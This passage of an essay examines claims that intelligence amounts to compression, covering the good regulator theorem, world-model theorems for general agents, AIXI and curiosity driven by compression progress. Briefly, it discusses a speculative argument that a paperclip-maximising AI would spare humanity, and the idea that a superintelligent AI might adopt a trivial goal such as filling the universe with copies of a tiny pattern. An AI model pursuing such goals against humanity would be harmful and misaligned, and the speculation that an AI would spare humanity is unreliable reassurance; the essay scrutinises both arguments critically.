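The comparison is unfair because the superficial rule can use probabilities too. If one swan in twenty isn't white, the rule "95% of swans are white" needs no list of exceptions, and a code based on it uses an average of 0.29 bits per swan, however many swans there are. A biologist who knows all about pigment but can't see the birds' genes needs just as many bits. The rule can also be improved without any knowledge of causes, by adding that Australian swans are black. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge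 that they haven't worked out how fast exceptions accumulate for different kinds of pattern, and their appendix omits the proofs.

A general obstacle is also that compressing data doesn't require knowing what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure affects both, but a forecaster can shorten her record of storms using the barometer readings alone. She needs to know that the barometer doesn't cause storms only if somebody tampers with it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that when two variables change at the same time, almost any probabilities for them are compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can plan well without knowing which is the cause, but it needs that knowledge to adapt to a changed environment.

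The final step in the argument is that the data come from reality and that organisms with badly distorted models die out. However, selection only removes errors that harm the organism. If a mouse loses one unit of food by running from a shadow and the equivalent of 1,000 units by ignoring a hawk, it should run whenever the chance of a hawk exceeds one in a thousand. A mouse that takes every shadow for a hawk may then behave perfectly, even if most of the shadows come from clouds. For language models, Dittrich and Kinne rely on the fact that human text comes from people who coped with the world successfully, but those people also wrote false things, such as horoscopes. The paper proposes several tests, such as whether compression efficiency predicts how well networks handle unfamiliar data, but reports no experiments.

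### Regulators and general agents

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a self-described speculative forum post, argues that compression helps an agent pursue any goal, not only survival, because compressing the world better gives the agent more accurate beliefs. The post infers that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would spare humanity, as a rich source of patterns it hadn't yet compressed. One reader wondered whether a superhuman mind might find better sources of novelty than a flourishing human society.

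An older theorem seems to support the general claim. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers devices that keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. The usual example, also used in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is a thermostat responding to changes in the outside temperature. According to the theorem, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible always responds to the same disturbance with the same action. Conant and Ashby regard this fixed pattern of responses as a model of the system.

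That is a very weak sense of "model". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) calls the theorem's title and summary badly misleading, because people usually take modelling to mean reconstructing how a system works. Richens and colleagues point out that the regulator may respond to every disturbance with the same action. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the theorem doesn't cover regulators with unnecessary complications. It proves a version that covers every good regulator but allows the model to be trivial. Conant and Ashby also define success only as making the outcome predictable, so a heater that always overheats the room to exactly 40 degrees would pass. Their theorem can't show that success leads to simplicity, because they build simplicity into the definition of the best regulator.

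Richens and his co-authors prove something more substantial. Their environments have finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then somebody who sees only its choices can work out the probability P of each possible result of each action, with an error of at most

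√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a robot will try to open a sticky door 100 times, but must first press one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A robot that succeeds as often as possible presses the right button when k is small and the left one when k is large. If it switches at k = 80, we can infer that the door opens about 80% of the time. For goals of depth 101 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 6 percentage points for such a door.

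The researchers also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see everything, and reduces the number of goals an agent must be able to achieve.

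The theorem is good evidence that an agent with many long-term goals needs to predict the consequences of its actions. It applies much less to other agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that depends only on its next step even if nobody can infer the probabilities from its choices. Even agents with longer horizons needn't learn about rare events if they only have to do fairly well. Being able to extract a model from an agent's choices also doesn't mean the agent uses one to plan.

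The theorem doesn't mention the length of the model either. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it. But Cifuentes observes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, so no physical memory could hold such a table for large n. An agent that can pursue all those goals has to compute its actions from something shorter. Competence at this many goals therefore requires compression when memory is limited, as it did for Block's conversation machine.

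### Keeping only what matters for reward

Few agents have to pursue every possible goal, and an agent with only one goal can predict what matters to that goal and ignore most of the world. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and three colleagues made this idea precise. They call two models value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing states, if planning calculations with either model give the same results, even if the models differ in every other way. DeepMind's program MuZero, which mastered chess and Go, uses a similar idea. Its designers trained the program's internal model to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions, but not to reproduce the board.

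Suppose a robot carries parcels along a corridor lined with television screens. Nearly all the bits in its camera images come from the screens, so compressing the images well would require a model of football and soap operas. A value-equivalent model can leave out the programmes and keep the positions of the doors. Better compression of the images would waste the robot's memory and time. But if its owner later asked what was on television, the robot couldn't answer using the smaller model.

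The case for a broad model is strongest for agents whose future goals are uncertain. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows for both broad and narrow models, since it notes that models may represent different parts of the world depending on what helps prediction and decision-making.

### Why AIXI needs a planner

An agent needs more than a perfect model of everything to choose an action. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, combines Solomonoff induction with a planner. The induction covers all programs that could be generating AIXI's observations and rewards, given its actions. For each available action, the planner averages the total future reward over the programs that fit the past, assuming that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step. AIXI then takes the action with the highest average.

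If we tell the planner to look for the lowest average reward instead, AIXI will seek the worst outcomes for itself, even though it predicts and compresses the past as well as before. Planning can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. The rules of chess fit on a page and are enough to predict the result of every move exactly, but with 30 legal moves in each position, the next ten moves can go in about 6 × 10¹⁴ ways. Compressing the rules by another few thousand bits wouldn't help anyone find the best of these.

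A bad choice of reference machine is also more dangerous for an agent that acts. A passive predictor with a bad starting bias can recover, because the data arrive whatever it predicts. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can fail to recover. On some reference machines, a very short program describes a world in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake, even though it can compress the experience it does have extremely well.

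### Four awkward cases

The word "universally" also has to survive some cases in which an agent has perfectly ordinary goals.

Saving memory is of little use when memory is plentiful. A harbour has about 700 high tides a year, and a table of them fits on a few pages. The positions of the Sun and Moon and some facts about the coast would give a more compact description of the tides over many years, but a fisherman with a printed table gains nothing from knowing it. However, somebody else had to use that description to calculate the table, and he needs a new table each year.

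Decompression also takes time, especially for objects with great logical depth. In principle the laws of particle physics imply most of chemistry, but deriving each result from them would take too long to be useful to a chemist. People who learn a unifying theory usually keep the facts it explains, so they store more than they did before.

Matching pennies is a harder case for the view that compression is useful, because the game rewards unpredictability. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first can notice this, always show heads, and come out about 20 pennies ahead every 100 rounds. The second player can avoid this only by choosing heads and tails at random with equal probability, which produces a record that no one can compress. Against such a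 player, even the best predictor only breaks even on average. Prediction still helps against weaker players, and a player without a coin to toss could use a pseudorandom generator, whose output has a short description that opponents can't find in time. So having a short description of one's own behaviour may help, provided that nobody else has it.

The remaining case is structure that doesn't matter to the goal, like the television programmes in the robot's corridor. It is probably the most common of the four, because the others depend on unusual abundance, haste or an opponent, while nearly every agent lives among patterns that have nothing to do with what it wants. An agent that learned them all would use time or energy to do so.

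### Rewarding compression itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes rewarding an agent for compression *progress*, the number of bits by which an improvement in its compressor shortens the record of its experience. If the compressor reduces the record to 8,000 bits today and an improved version reduces the same record to 7,000 tomorrow, the reward is 1,000. The agent gets no reward for white noise, because no improvement is possible, or for a pattern it has mastered, because no improvement is left. It should therefore seek out things it can learn but hasn't learned yet. Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains essential aspects of curiosity, art, science, music and jokes.

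Pursuing compression progress is an appealing way to make a machine explore, since looking for learnable patterns is a reasonable strategy when the machine doesn't know its future tasks. Problems arise when compression progress is the machine's only goal.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises two problems. The first, which Looks credits to Rayhawk, is that people aren't interested in everything that counts as interesting by this definition. For example, if an AI with Yudkowsky's encrypting devices revealed a 1,000-bit key that explained a million bits which had looked random, its record would suddenly shrink by about 999,000 bits, an enormous reward for learning one arbitrary number.

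Looks's other caveat is that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, which means that a short delay matters a lot to them if it starts now and hardly at all if it starts next year. He argues that people therefore also like rewards structured to keep them from being satisfied too soon, and that this preference often overrides the one for compression progress. A serial that withholds the murderer's name until the last episode might be an example, since a viewer who only wanted to compress the plot would read the ending first. If Looks is right, curiosity of Schmidhuber's kind is at most one of the drives behind human art.

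Dittrich and Kinne object instead that an agent motivated by progress might keep finding new but superficial patterns and never settle on the causes behind them. They say that *efficient* compression would prevent this, but the barometer example suggests that it might not.

### Do smarter agents have simpler goals?

If intelligence compresses beliefs, it might compress goals too. Some writers on AI safety argue that beliefs and goals aren't sharply distinct, since wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. An agent with many conflicting goals also has trouble acting coherently, so it looks for principles that unite them, as moral philosophers do. On this argument, a very intelligent AI could end up with an extremely simple goal, such as filling the universe with copies of a tiny pattern that means nothing to us.

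A critic replies that this confuses a goal with its description. Suppose an AI wants to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers up to ten. When it discovers the concept of an even number, it can state its goal in fewer bits, but it will choose the same numbers as before. The description is shorter because the AI has a better vocabulary, not because the goal has become simpler.

The argument's defenders answer that some goals can't survive a change of vocabulary. A person who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, she could keep exactly the same goal only if she imagined a whole world with different physics. She is more likely to replace it with something simple in her new picture of the world, such as reaching the poles or going into space. That seems right, and it shows that learning can change what an agent wants. But her old goal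 rested on a mistake, and the AI that wants even numbers has no similar reason to change because it hasn't made one.

Another reply is that smarter agents represent more. A good mathematician probably has a more compact grasp of calculus than a beginner, while a mouse has none. The mathematician also has goals that the beginner couldn't state, such as proving a particular theorem. Dogs seem to want more complicated things than single-celled organisms do, and people want more complicated things than dogs do. Each representation may get shorter while the total grows. The comparison across species is only suggestive, because animals differ in much besides intelligence, but the trend is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

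It is also unclear what would select for simple goals. An agent with a complicated goal has no reason to swap it for a shorter one, because the swap would be a loss by its present standards. Training could still favour simple goals if the bits they save were valuable. But an extra 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte, while Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so a shortage of memory would put much more pressure on such a system to compress its knowledge than its goals.
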